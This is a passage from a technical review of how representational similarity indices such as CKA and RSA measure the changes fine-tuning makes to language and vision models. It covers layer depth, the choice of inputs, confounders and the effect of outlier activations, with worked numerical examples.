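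Almost every RoBERTa and ALBERT model had the two blocks, and RoBERTa's were often sharper. ELECTRA mostly lacked them. On many tasks its later layers differed from one another up to the second-to-last, and only a few tasks, such as rating film reviews, produced a faint version of the pattern. ELECTRA was pretrained to detect replaced words, while the other two models learned to fill in hidden ones. Phang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but they did not test it. The finding applies to particular models and one token position, so the two blocks are not a general signature of fine-tuning.

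### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer fine-tuning methods often update only a small part of a model. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) train one slice of a weight matrix at a time, where a slice is a few adjacent rows or columns, then freeze it and move on to another. A slice's rank is the number of rows or columns it contains. To see how rank affects the representation, they tuned RoBERTa at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7 on six tasks and computed linear CKA at each layer.

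The effect of rank on CKA depended on the task. For recognising paraphrases and duplicate questions, CKA in the final layer stayed high even at the larger ranks. For sentiment and grammatical acceptability, CKA fell as rank grew, especially in the upper layers. Kowsher and colleagues conclude that familiar tasks need only modest adjustments, while unfamiliar ones need broader changes.

The baseline for every tuned model was a version of RoBERTa already trained for 100 steps on the paraphrase task, instead of the original RoBERTa. Some of the change needed for paraphrases had therefore happened before the measurement began. This baseline suits the study's question about familiarity, but the scores don't measure the full distance from the pretrained model.

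*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* gives some of the clearest numbers for a full before-and-after comparison. The study pretrained four small language models on Wikipedia text, with two to eight layers and at most 57 million non-embedding parameters, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom, such as "Who took a walk?". After each pass through the fine-tuning data, it computed linear CKA between the fine-tuned and pretrained models on 500 validation examples, averaging the activations over each text.

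The early layers stayed stable, while similarity in the deeper ones fell sharply, to between about 0.25 and 0.49. The tuning also improved the models considerably. The largest had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 65.8 when all its weights could change, against 44.7 when the layers stayed frozen. These models are small, and the results may not hold for models with billions of parameters, which have far more room to learn a task without reorganising their representations.

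In its comparison of robot-control models, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* studied a much larger network, OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. For each layer, it averaged each model's activations over 50 images and took the cosine between the two averages, rather than using any of the indices from the previous section. It repeated this for four sets of simulated tasks.

| Layer | Cosine between the two versions |
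|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 |
| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 |
| 31 | 0.917–0.938 |

The paper bases its claim that fine-tuning reshaped the final third of the layers on these figures. But both versions had been fine-tuned on the same robot tasks, one to produce movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous values. The table therefore shows how two kinds of fine-tuning differ, and does not show any change common to both. The paper's comparison of four continuous versions, each tuned on a different set of tasks, supports this narrower reading. Their cosines with each other at the last layer were 0.973 to 0.992, so the output format made more difference there than the choice of tasks.

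The cosines above 0.999 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a cosine between averages can't detect changes in how a layer distinguishes images.

### Do later layers change most?

Most of these results indicate that they do, across BERT-style classifiers, small text generators and a robot controller. The four language models in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* fit the same pattern. This agreement holds across different indices and inputs, so one faulty measurement is unlikely to explain it.

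The pattern may not have much to do with fine-tuning. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* trained a small image network from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used CKA to compare each layer before and after training. The early layers again changed less than the later ones, even though the network had no pretrained features to preserve. The paper warns against interpreting a small change in early layers without a comparison, such as the networks trained from scratch that Neyshabur and colleagues used.

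The same study also shows that the early layers can change a good deal. It fine-tuned networks pretrained on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images in each case. The early layers hardly changed when the images had their original labels. They changed more when the class labels were swapped, or when the images showed house numbers instead of objects, and they changed most when the labels were random. After tuning on random labels, the network's representations were closer to those at random initialization than to those after pretraining.

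Random labels had the opposite effect on networks trained from scratch, reducing the change, especially in the early layers. How much the early layers change therefore depends on both the starting weights and the task. Most of the language studies tuned models on tasks for which pretrained features are useful, and such tasks require little change in the early layers.

### Why the score might fall with depth

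Later layers could have the lowest scores because fine-tuning changes their weights more. Small changes throughout the network could also add up, so that the last layer shows the total. Or the activations could change by similar amounts everywhere, with the index responding more strongly in layers whose variance is spread differently over the principal components. These explanations can all be true at once. But a researcher deciding which layers to retrain or inspect needs to know where the weights changed, and a low score in the last layer doesn't show that if the change came from earlier layers.

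*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) may offer some evidence for larger updates. It compares BERT's "self attention weights" before and after tuning and finds that the top layers change most, and that they change more for part-of-speech tagging than for paraphrase recognition. If these weights are parameters, this is the result larger updates would produce. But the phrase often means the attention patterns computed for particular inputs, and those would also change if only the layers below had changed.

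ALBERT provides a better test of whether later layers change more because their weights are updated more, though Phang and colleagues do not use it this way. Its layers share the same weights, so fine-tuning changes the weights of layer 2 and layer 20 identically. The later layers' representations still ended up far from those of the base model, while the early layers' representations stayed close. Larger weight updates in later layers can't explain that result, but they may contribute in models such as BERT and RoBERTa, where each layer has its own weights.

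This could be because changes accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose a layer's representation has one direction, and fine-tuning makes each of 12 layers turn the pattern of responses a further 5 degrees. CKA is then the squared cosine of the total angle. The angles add up if every layer turns the pattern the same way, but if each turns it in a new, unrelated direction, the cosines multiply and the total angle grows much more slowly.

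| After layer | CKA, all turns in the same direction | CKA, turns in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

Every layer contributes equally to the change in this example, but the first column looks as if the last few layers changed most. The second column shows that accumulated changes don't always make similarity fall steeply. They do when the layers shift the representation in a consistent direction, which is plausible for fine-tuning because all the layers are trained on the same objective.

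The variance spectrum matters because CKA weights directions by their variance in both models. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same new direction to two layers, with a singular value of 5. One layer already has a direction with a singular value of 10, and the other has one of 4. The formula from the previous section gives

CKA = 100 / √(100² + 25²) = 0.97 for the first layer

CKA = 16 / √(16² + 25²) = 0.54 for the second

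The same addition barely changes the score in one layer and nearly halves it in the other. A falling curve could therefore reflect differences between layers that already existed in the base model.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The OpenVLA cosines also fall in the later layers, and they don't depend on how variance is spread across inputs, because the averaging removes that variance. The cosines in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* also fall towards the top of BERT, and they don't weight principal components as CKA does.

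But cosines have a related weakness, which is that they can rise even when the difference between two models remains. This probably happens in the first rows of the OpenVLA table. The two versions differ slightly at layer 0, which the paper attributes to their input embeddings, and then agree almost perfectly from layer 1 to layer 15. One explanation is that layer 1 adds a large component common to both models, which makes the existing difference small by comparison.

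In *SliceFine*, differences in how variance is spread across principal components may also affect the comparison of CKA between tasks. Kowsher and colleagues report that a few components hold over 85% of the variance for the paraphrase and duplicate-question tasks, while the variance for sentiment and grammatical acceptability is spread over more components. CKA is less sensitive to changes in small directions when a few large ones dominate, so it would tend to stay higher on the first two tasks even if fine-tuning changed the small directions equally on all four. The models' predictions also shifted less on the first two tasks, which suggests that at least part of the difference in CKA reflects a real difference in how much fine-tuning changed the models.

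### Tests that would separate the explanations

Freezing layers would show how much of the change in a layer's representations comes from the layers below it. A researcher could freeze the top half of a network, tune the bottom half, and compute CKA between the base and tuned models at every layer. Any fall in CKA in the top half would have to come from changed inputs. Tuning only the top half would show how much its representations change when the layers below stay the same.

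Wu and colleagues and *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* both froze the bottom layers of their models, but they did so to test task performance. Wu and colleagues found that performance stayed comparable to full fine-tuning, so the lower layers did not need to change for the model to learn the task. In ordinary fine-tuning these layers do change, and their changes may still account for part of the low similarity scores in higher layers.

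*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* comes closer to the test. In one condition, it trained only the token embeddings and the output layer, and froze every layer between them. It measured how well a simple classifier could find the answers from each frozen layer's activations before and after this training. The accuracy changed, although the weights of those layers had not. The study calls this an adaptation effect and treats it as a complication, but it is also direct evidence that a change at the bottom of a network alters the representations above it. Computing CKA on the same checkpoints would show how large the effect is compared with the curves discussed here.

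A drawback of freezing is that the remaining layers may learn to compensate, so the result describes a different fine-tuning run. Comparing each layer's own contribution avoids this, because it needs no further training. In the transformer networks discussed here, a layer adds its output to the activations it receives, through what is called a residual connection. Let h be the activations entering a layer in the base model and f(h) what the layer adds to them, with h′ and f′ for the tuned model. Leaving aside any rescaling after the addition, the difference between the two models after that layer is

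(h′ − h) + [f(h′) − f(h)] + [f′(h′) − f(h′)]

The term h′ − h is the existing difference, carried forward unchanged. The middle term is the base layer's response to the altered input. Only the last term comes from the layer's new weights, and a researcher can measure it by running the base layer on the tuned model's activations. If later layers change most, this term should grow with depth.

Phang and colleagues, again for a different purpose, removed the top layers of tuned models and fed the activations of an earlier layer directly to the existing classifier. RoBERTa tuned on restaurant and business reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. The four layers added little that the classifier needed, so most of the useful change must have been present before them. This favours accumulation over large late changes, but it doesn't measure the last term in the formula.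 A tuned layer that does almost nothing may still have changed a great deal if its base version did a lot.

Testing for the effect of the spectrum takes less work than either of these, requiring only the singular values of each layer in both models and a second index that weights directions differently from CKA. If CKA falls with depth while Procrustes distance and CCA remain flat, the fall mostly reflects how variance is distributed. If all three show greater change in later layers, the spectrum may affect the size of the fall but is unlikely to be its cause.

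## How far does the result depend on the inputs chosen?

A similarity score compares two models on one set of inputs. A different set of inputs can give a different score, even though neither model has changed. The researcher has to choose which texts to use, whether to format them as a conversation, and which tokens' activations to record.

### The same tuned model on two kinds of text

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* directly tested how the choice of text affects the result. It fine-tuned one BERT model on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, and another on SQuAD, which pairs questions with passages that contain the answers. It then used RSA to compare each fine-tuned model with the base model, once on 5,000 random tokens from unseen examples of the fine-tuning task and once on 5,000 random tokens from ordinary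 Wikipedia sentences.

The top layers changed most on both Wikipedia text and task examples, but they changed much more on the task examples. On Wikipedia, the second-to-last layer of the MNLI model still had a similarity of 0.84 with the base model. Using training examples instead of unseen ones made little difference, so memorisation didn't cause the larger change. The pattern also held when the inputs were single premises or questions, so the pairing of two texts didn't cause it either.

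The study concludes that fine-tuning changes how BERT represents the tuning domain and leaves the rest mostly as it was. The word "domain" can be misleading for the model tuned on SQuAD, because SQuAD's passages themselves come from Wikipedia. The two sets of inputs for that model differed more in whether a question came with the text than in where the text came from.

Another possible explanation is that random Wikipedia sentences are more varied than task examples. Large differences between inputs raise an RSA score when both models represent those differences in the same way, so Wikipedia could have scored higher even if fine-tuning had changed the representations of both kinds of text equally. Running the SQuAD model on MNLI pairs and the MNLI model on SQuAD questions would help to separate the explanations. If each model changes most on its own task, the variety of the inputs can't fully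 explain the result.

A high similarity score on general text is weak evidence that fine-tuning had no effect there. For example, narrow fine-tuning can shift the average activations on unrelated text, but centring removes that shift before the score is computed. Task examples are the natural choice for studying how the model learned its task, and general text for studying side effects.

### Two domains in one score

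Mixing several kinds of text looks like a way to avoid the choice, but the pooled score can hide what happened within each kind.

Suppose half the inputs are recipes and half are contracts. In the base model, one direction separates the two domains and has a variance of 9. Ten other directions, with a variance of 0.1 each, distinguish inputs within each domain. Fine-tuning doesn't change the first direction but replaces the other ten with ten unrelated ones of the same variance.

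In the general formula for linear CKA, the domain direction contributes 9 × 9 = 81. The old and new within-domain directions contribute nothing because they are unrelated. Each model's normalising term is the sum of its squared variances, 81 + 10 × 0.1² = 81.1.

CKA = 81 / 81.1 = 0.999

CKA computed on the recipes alone is 0. Every recipe has the same position along the domain direction, so centring removes that direction and leaves only the ten that were replaced. (A real sample would score somewhat above 0, by an amount that depends on the number of inputs.) The same is true of the contracts. The pooled score is almost perfect even though the model no longer distinguishes one recipe from another by any of the properties it used before.

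The proportions of the mixture also matter. If two domains lie 6 units apart and one supplies a share q of the inputs, the variance along the direction separating them is 36q(1 − q), which equals 9 when each domain supplies half.

| Share of contracts | Variance between domains | Pooled CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 3.24 | 0.991 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The two models are the same in every row. Even a small minority of contracts is enough to push the score close to 1.

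Something similar can happen without separate domains when an easy feature takes up most of the variance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two features of different difficulty and compared the networks with RSA. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

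The simplest remedy is to report a score for each domain. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) splits inputs in this way for small language models trained on artificial grammars. It looks separately at strings that belong to a part of the grammar and strings that don't, and finds that the representations within each group align more closely when the models are trained on that part first. Another remedy is to subtract each domain's average before pooling, which gives 0 in the recipe example.

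Changing the kernel may also help. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) describes linear CKA as focusing on the global structure of the inputs, and RBF CKA with a small bandwidth as measuring local structure. But the bandwidth must be small compared with the distances between recipes. A wider bandwidth would still give every pair of recipes a high kernel value and every recipe–contract pair a low one in both models.

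### Which tokens become rows

Conversational models are tuned on messages wrapped in a chat template, a fixed format with special markers for where each speaker's turn begins. These markers appear in every tuning example but are usually rare in the base model's training data. Inputs that use the template are therefore normal for the tuned model but unfamiliar to the base model, and some of the measured difference may come from the base model's response to the markers. Leaving the template out gives the base model its usual kind of input, but not the tuned model. Because neither option is neutral, it makes sense to compute the score both ways.

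The researcher then has to choose a token position, and how much of the text is available at that position depends on the model. In BERT, every token can draw on the whole text, while in GPT-type models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

In BERT-style models, the first token is a marker that feeds the classifier and can summarise the whole text. Phang and colleagues used this token. In a GPT-type model, the first token can't draw on the text after it. If it is a fixed marker, its activations are the same for every input, so centring turns them all into zeros and CKA becomes zero divided by zero.

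In a GPT-type model, the last token is the only position with access to the whole prompt, and the model's answer begins from it. With a template, the last token is the same marker every time, so the rows of the activation matrix differ only in what the model has gathered from the prompt. Without a template, some prompts may end in a question mark and others in a noun, and the Gram matrix will partly reflect that difference.

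Averaging activations over tokens reduces the influence of individual words, but it also dilutes local changes. If fine-tuning alters the activations at one token in a 100-token text, the average changes by only a hundredth as much.

When every token gets its own row, long texts count for more than short ones. In any model's early layers, tokens of the same word tend to have similar activations. Template tokens, if included, repeat in every prompt and probably form tight clusters away from the rest, much like a second domain. A few tokens can also have activations extreme enough to sway the score on their own.

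Recording only the token that feeds the classifier probably makes the effect of fine-tuning look larger, because training acts most directly on that position. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* found that BERT's output layer is particularly sensitive to the form of the output, which is read from the first token for MNLI and from spans of text for SQuAD. The choice of token may help explain why Phang and colleagues found little similarity to the base model in the later layers of their ALBERT entailment model, whereas the MNLI model in the BERT study scored 0.84 near the top on random Wikipedia tokens. The two studies also used different models, texts and indices, so we can't tell from the scores how much the token position contributed.

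### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two pictures that match almost pixel for pixel will produce similar activations in the first layers of nearly any network, and two very different pictures will usually produce different ones. The Gram matrices of two networks can therefore look alike because both resemble the matrix of similarities between the inputs. The inputs are then a confounder, a common cause that makes the two Gram matrices correlate.

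In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested CKA on ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They made two damaged copies by adding different random noise to every weight. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, CKA was higher between the first layers of the two damaged copies (0.99) than between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 (0.95).

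Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can predict. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. The corrected table for the first model is

K̃ = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

The coefficient α comes from an ordinary linear regression of K's entries on those of K⁰. The second model's table L has its own coefficient. Subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero, rescale the table and then compute CKA. They call the result deconfounded CKA (dCKA). The RSA version does the same subtraction with tables of squared distances, then computes Spearman's correlation without correcting eigenvalues or rescaling. Both versions keep the original indices' invariance to rotation and uniform rescaling.

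In the ResNet example, dCKA was 0.43 for the damaged copies and 0.72 for the base and tuned models, which restores the expected order. The confound is strongest in shallow layers, so it may also be why CKA curves for fine-tuned models start near 1 and fall with depth.

### Does the correction work for fine-tuning?

Cui and colleagues tested dCKA on fine-tuned image and text models. They tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 separately on photographs, clip art, sketches and quick doodles. They also tuned the language model XLM-RoBERTa to rate how similar two sentences are, separately in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They repeated each run ten times. To measure how far each domain was from the original one, they trained a weak classifier to tell the two apart. They took a higher test loss to mean that the domains were more similar.

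The hypothesis was that a model tuned on a more distant domain would end up less similar to its base. The table gives Spearman's correlation between domain similarity and model similarity.

| Data | CKA | dCKA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Text | −0.36 | 0.92 |

For text, uncorrected CKA had the order partly backwards, with models tuned on more distant languages tending to look closer to the base.

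The striking text result is less secure than it looks. Each correlation rests on only four domains, however many times the training was repeated. The test also assumes that tuning on a language far from English, such as Russian, changes the model more. That may not hold for XLM-RoBERTa, which had already seen all four languages in pretraining. A correlation with domain distance supports dCKA only if the assumption is right.

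dCKA's advantage over CKA was much smaller in a test against behaviour. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and tested whether networks with more similar representations also had more similar accuracy on corrupted images. The average rank correlation was weak for both indices, at 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for dCKA.

The correction also works less well in deeper layers. Another test measured how often each index rated networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, dCKA did so for every pair, while CKA did so for none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, both indices failed almost completely. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers may really differ between the two datasets, or that the inputs may affect those layers in a way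 that simple subtraction can no longer remove. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the inputs' helped somewhat in deep layers, but it discards what the earlier layers contributed.

The recipe example shows how subtraction can fall short even when everything is linear. Suppose the raw inputs have the same variance of 9 between domains, along with ten within-domain directions of variance 1 that neither model retains. The regression then gives

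α = 81 / (81 + 10) = 0.89

About 11% of the domain difference remains in both tables. Removing the negative eigenvalues gives a dCKA of 0.91, still far from the 0 within each domain. The correction would work perfectly here only if the raw inputs differed in nothing but their domain.

It is also unclear how to define K⁰ for text, because words, unlike pixels, are not numbers that can go straight into an inner product. The model's own token embeddings are one option, though fine-tuning may change those as well. A separate sentence-embedding model is another, but K⁰ would then depend on which texts that model represents as similar.

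### When two features vary together

The choice of inputs can also make two models look similar when they rely on different features that happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. In their simplest case, one system compares stimuli by the distance between them and the other by the angle. On a dataset of birds and bicycles, distance and angle varied together, and the two systems' tables were highly correlated. On a dataset of dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle no longer varied together, and the correlation between the same two systems' tables was low.

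They then produced the effect in real networks. One network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images normally. Another learned from images with a single added pixel whose position indicated the class. They placed the pixels close together for classes that the first network represented as similar. The second network was near chance on images without the pixel, so it had learned almost nothing about the objects. Its RSA score with the normal network was low on those images, but on images with the pixel it was about as high as the score between two normal networks.

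The pixel positions were artificial and unlikely to occur by accident, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories produce similar patterns. Cats and dogs are more like each other than like ships in shape, in colour and in texture. A model that uses texture and one that uses shape could therefore produce similar tables.

This matters for fine-tuning because tuned models often pick up shortcuts. If fine-tuning replaces a useful feature with a shortcut that usually accompanies it, the similarity score may still be high on ordinary task examples. Examples that separate the feature from the shortcut would reveal the change, much as the specially built sentence pairs revealed differences between BERT models that performed equally well on the standard test. Dujmović and colleagues warn that regression may not remove such confounds, because the researcher has to know what they are.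 Subtracting a table of pixel similarities would hardly help with the single-pixel network, since one pixel contributes almost nothing to that table.

The choice of inputs can also create or hide a difference that has no effect on the task. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by 45 degrees gives a second code. For any task that treats all directions alike, the second code works as well as the first once the next layer is adjusted to match.

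Their formula for the Gram matrix can be used to compute linear CKA between the two codes. With test stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, CKA is 0.82. Moving every stimulus by 22.5 degrees makes the two Gram matrices identical, and CKA is 1. The example shows that when there are only a few inputs, the choice of inputs can determine whether two codes look different or identical. It is unknown whether fine-tuning moves language models between equivalent codes like these.

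### Paraphrases and other domains

A common way to check that a result doesn't depend on the inputs is to reword them. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* used 150 prompts to compute a CKA curve for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, and the third-to-last layer stood out. Paraphrased prompts gave almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.99 across layers. Repeating the fine-tuning with three different random seeds also gave almost the same curve. The paper calls its experiments illustrative because they support a broader argument, but it ran them on real models and released the material to reproduce them.

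The check is evidence that the location of the change doesn't depend on the exact wording. It is weaker evidence about the size of the change, because correlation is unaffected by scale. If the paraphrases had halved the divergence at every layer, the correlation would still have been 1.

Paraphrasing the prompts also can't show that the result holds in other domains, because the paraphrases all still ask for medical advice. They still differ from one another mainly in symptoms and urgency, so the same directions carry most of the variance, and the index weights them as before. In the recipe example, rewording every text would leave the pooled score at 0.999 and the score for recipes at 0, so both would look stable even though they point to opposite conclusions.

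Cui and colleagues measured how much harder it is to get consistent results across domains. They made six copies of a pretrained ResNet-18, adding more noise to the weights of each successive copy, so they knew the correct order of similarity to the original. They then checked how often CKA clearly separated one copy from the next.

| Inputs | CKA | dCKA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 samples of ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 65% | 80% |
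| 19 kinds of corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 18% | 29% |

Using different images from one source is roughly like the paraphrase check, although new images vary more than reworded prompts do. Even the corrupted sets were versions of the same photographs, with changes such as altered contrast or added blur. Switching from medical questions to computer code is presumably a larger change.

Comparisons between different language models give some evidence that the choice of inputs affects the result. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of models on four datasets, covering general text, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics problem. The scores from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed relatively poorly with those from WikiText, which is general prose. A base model and its fine-tuned version have more in common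 than the models in these pairs, so the choice of inputs could affect their scores less.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* offers a procedure that would transfer easily to fine-tuning. It computes the similarity of many pairs of models on one dataset, does the same on a second, and correlates the two lists. A researcher could take ten tuned versions of one base, score each against the base on medical questions and again on general text, and see whether the same versions rank as most changed. Since this correlation also ignores the absolute level of similarity, the researcher should report the scores beside it. One base and one tuned version give too few pairs for this procedure, but their layer curves can still be compared across domains. For the Qwen model, a researcher could repeat the analysis on prompts about cooking or car repair and check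 whether the third-to-last layer still stands out.

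## How much can a few dimensions or data points sway the score?

CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, and in language models a handful of activations can be thousands of times larger than the others. A score that includes these activations may reflect little else, whichever texts the researcher chooses.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In an early study, *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few dimensions can dominate similarity measures simpler than CKA. They took random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, computed the cosine between the tokens' activations in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and divided each cosine into the contributions of the 768 dimensions. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension supplied about 99% or more of the average cosine. When they removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer, the cosines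 from the other 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original ones. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance. They called these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions" and found none in older word embeddings such as Word2Vec.

Rogue dimensions have an unusual average and an unusual variance. Centring removes the average but not the variance, so only the variance affects CKA. The average can still affect an uncentred cosine between an input's activations in the base and tuned models. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension stayed at 180 and fine-tuning replaced the other 767 with unrelated values, the cosine would still be about 0.99.

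In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) define an outlier dimension as one whose median activation ranks among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. In the last layers of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

A massive activation is a single number, whereas an outlier dimension is a whole column. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. The largest it lists for LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. In that model, massive activations occur in only two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The paper also identifies 10 outlier dimensions in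 LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contains massive activations.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions also occur at different depths. Massive activations emerge in the first few layers, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers. Outlier dimensions are most common in the last layer. A few extreme rows are therefore more likely to distort a middle-layer score, while a few extreme columns are more likely to distort a last-layer score.

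*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports maximum activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, a very small number of principal components was enough to explain 90% or even 95% of the variance, and the number needed rose again only in the very last layers. BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 showed no such collapse. Li and Subramani link the collapse to outlier dimensions, but the size and depth of the 8,000 maximum look more like those of massive activations. The maximum alone doesn't show whether the value was that high at most tokens or at only a few.

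### An outlier that both models have

An outlier that fine-tuning doesn't change can hide other changes, just as the direction separating recipes from contracts did. Even if the outlier holds only half the variance and 25 other components divide the rest equally, replacing all 25 with unrelated ones still leaves CKA at 0.96.

Fine-tuning probably leaves most massive activations in place. Sun and colleagues found them at the same kinds of tokens in LLaMA2-7B and its conversational version, LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

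This could help explain why CKA often falls only in the last layers. In a model like Qwen2.5, a few huge activations could keep the score near 1 throughout the middle layers, hiding changes that would become visible once those activations faded. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* found the largest divergence at about the depth where this would happen, in the third-to-last layer of the Qwen2.5 model tuned on harmful medical advice. The explanation works only if the rows included tokens with massive activations, and Li and Subramani studied larger Qwen2.5 models than the one tuned on medical advice.

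Averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, and the largest is about −1,278. It contributes −26 to its dimension's average over a 50-token text and −13 over a 100-token text, while the median activation's magnitude is only 0.4. The averaged representations of two texts would therefore differ mainly according to the texts' lengths, and CKA would be close to 1 for any two models with this activation.

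Extreme inputs can also create similarity between layers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) notes that the later layers of very wide and very deep networks often form a block with high CKA between them. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced this block to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics. The blocks that Phang and colleagues found in fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT could have the same cause. Recomputing those CKA maps without the inputs that have the largest activations would test this.

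### An outlier that only one model has

The opposite error occurs when an outlier appears or moves during fine-tuning and little else changes. One example shows both errors. Suppose a layer represents 1,001 inputs along 25 directions of equal variance, and the inputs' average squared distance from the centre is 1. One input also lies a distance c away from the rest along an extra dimension. In the middle column of the table, only the tuned model has this outlier, and everything else is identical. In the last column, both models have the outlier, and fine-tuning has replaced the other 25 directions with uncorrelated ones.

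| Distance c | CKA when only the outlier differs | CKA when only the outlier is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.9996 |

At a distance of 30, two models that agree on 1,000 of 1,001 inputs have a CKA of 0.22, while two models that agree on almost nothing have a CKA of 0.95. Distances like these occur in language models. The two largest activations that Sun and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B would put a token about 3,000 from the origin. Judging by the percentiles they report for the other activations, an ordinary token is probably only 20 to 30 from the origin, so the first token would be at least 100 times as far away.

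Davari and colleagues proved where the middle column ends. They divide the inputs of a centred representation X into two groups. In a copy of X, they leave the group S where it is and move all the other inputs a distance c in one common direction. As c grows without limit, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √PR

- **ρ** is the fraction of the inputs that belong to S.
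- **‖m‖²** is the squared distance in X from the average of S to the average of all inputs.
- **E‖x‖²** is the average squared distance of a single input from the average of all inputs.
- **PR** is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal components. It estimates how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. It equals 25 when 25 components have equal variance and is close to 1 when one component dominates.

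For a single outlier, S can be the outlier itself. The theorem then moves the other 1,000 inputs, but after centring only the separation between the two groups remains. Davari and colleagues prove that the limit is the same whichever group is S. In the example, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1/1,000. The outlier's squared distance from the centre was initially average, so ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² is 1. With a participation ratio of 25, √PR is 5, and the limit is 0.001 × 1 × 5 = 0.005.

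The product of the first two factors is the share of X's variance that lies between the two groups. When the groups are extremely far apart, the copy's Gram matrix depends only on which group each input is in, not on the direction of the move. CKA is then low unless the same division was already a major part of the original geometry.

The formula also shows when moving a group barely lowers CKA. In the earlier example with recipes and contracts, the difference between the two domains accounted for 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio was 1.23. As all the contracts move further from the recipes, CKA approaches 0.9 × √1.23, or 0.999. Davari and colleagues are right that the result holds for any group, but how far CKA falls depends on which group moves.

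### Moving points in practice

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart, then moved all the points of one cube in a random direction. The distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case, because the small gap between the cubes accounted for less than half a percent of the original variance.

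RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was half the median distance or equal to it. With a bandwidth of 0.2 of the median, the move didn't change the score at all, but Davari and colleagues found such a narrow kernel much less informative in general, because it may capture only trivial relationships between close neighbours.

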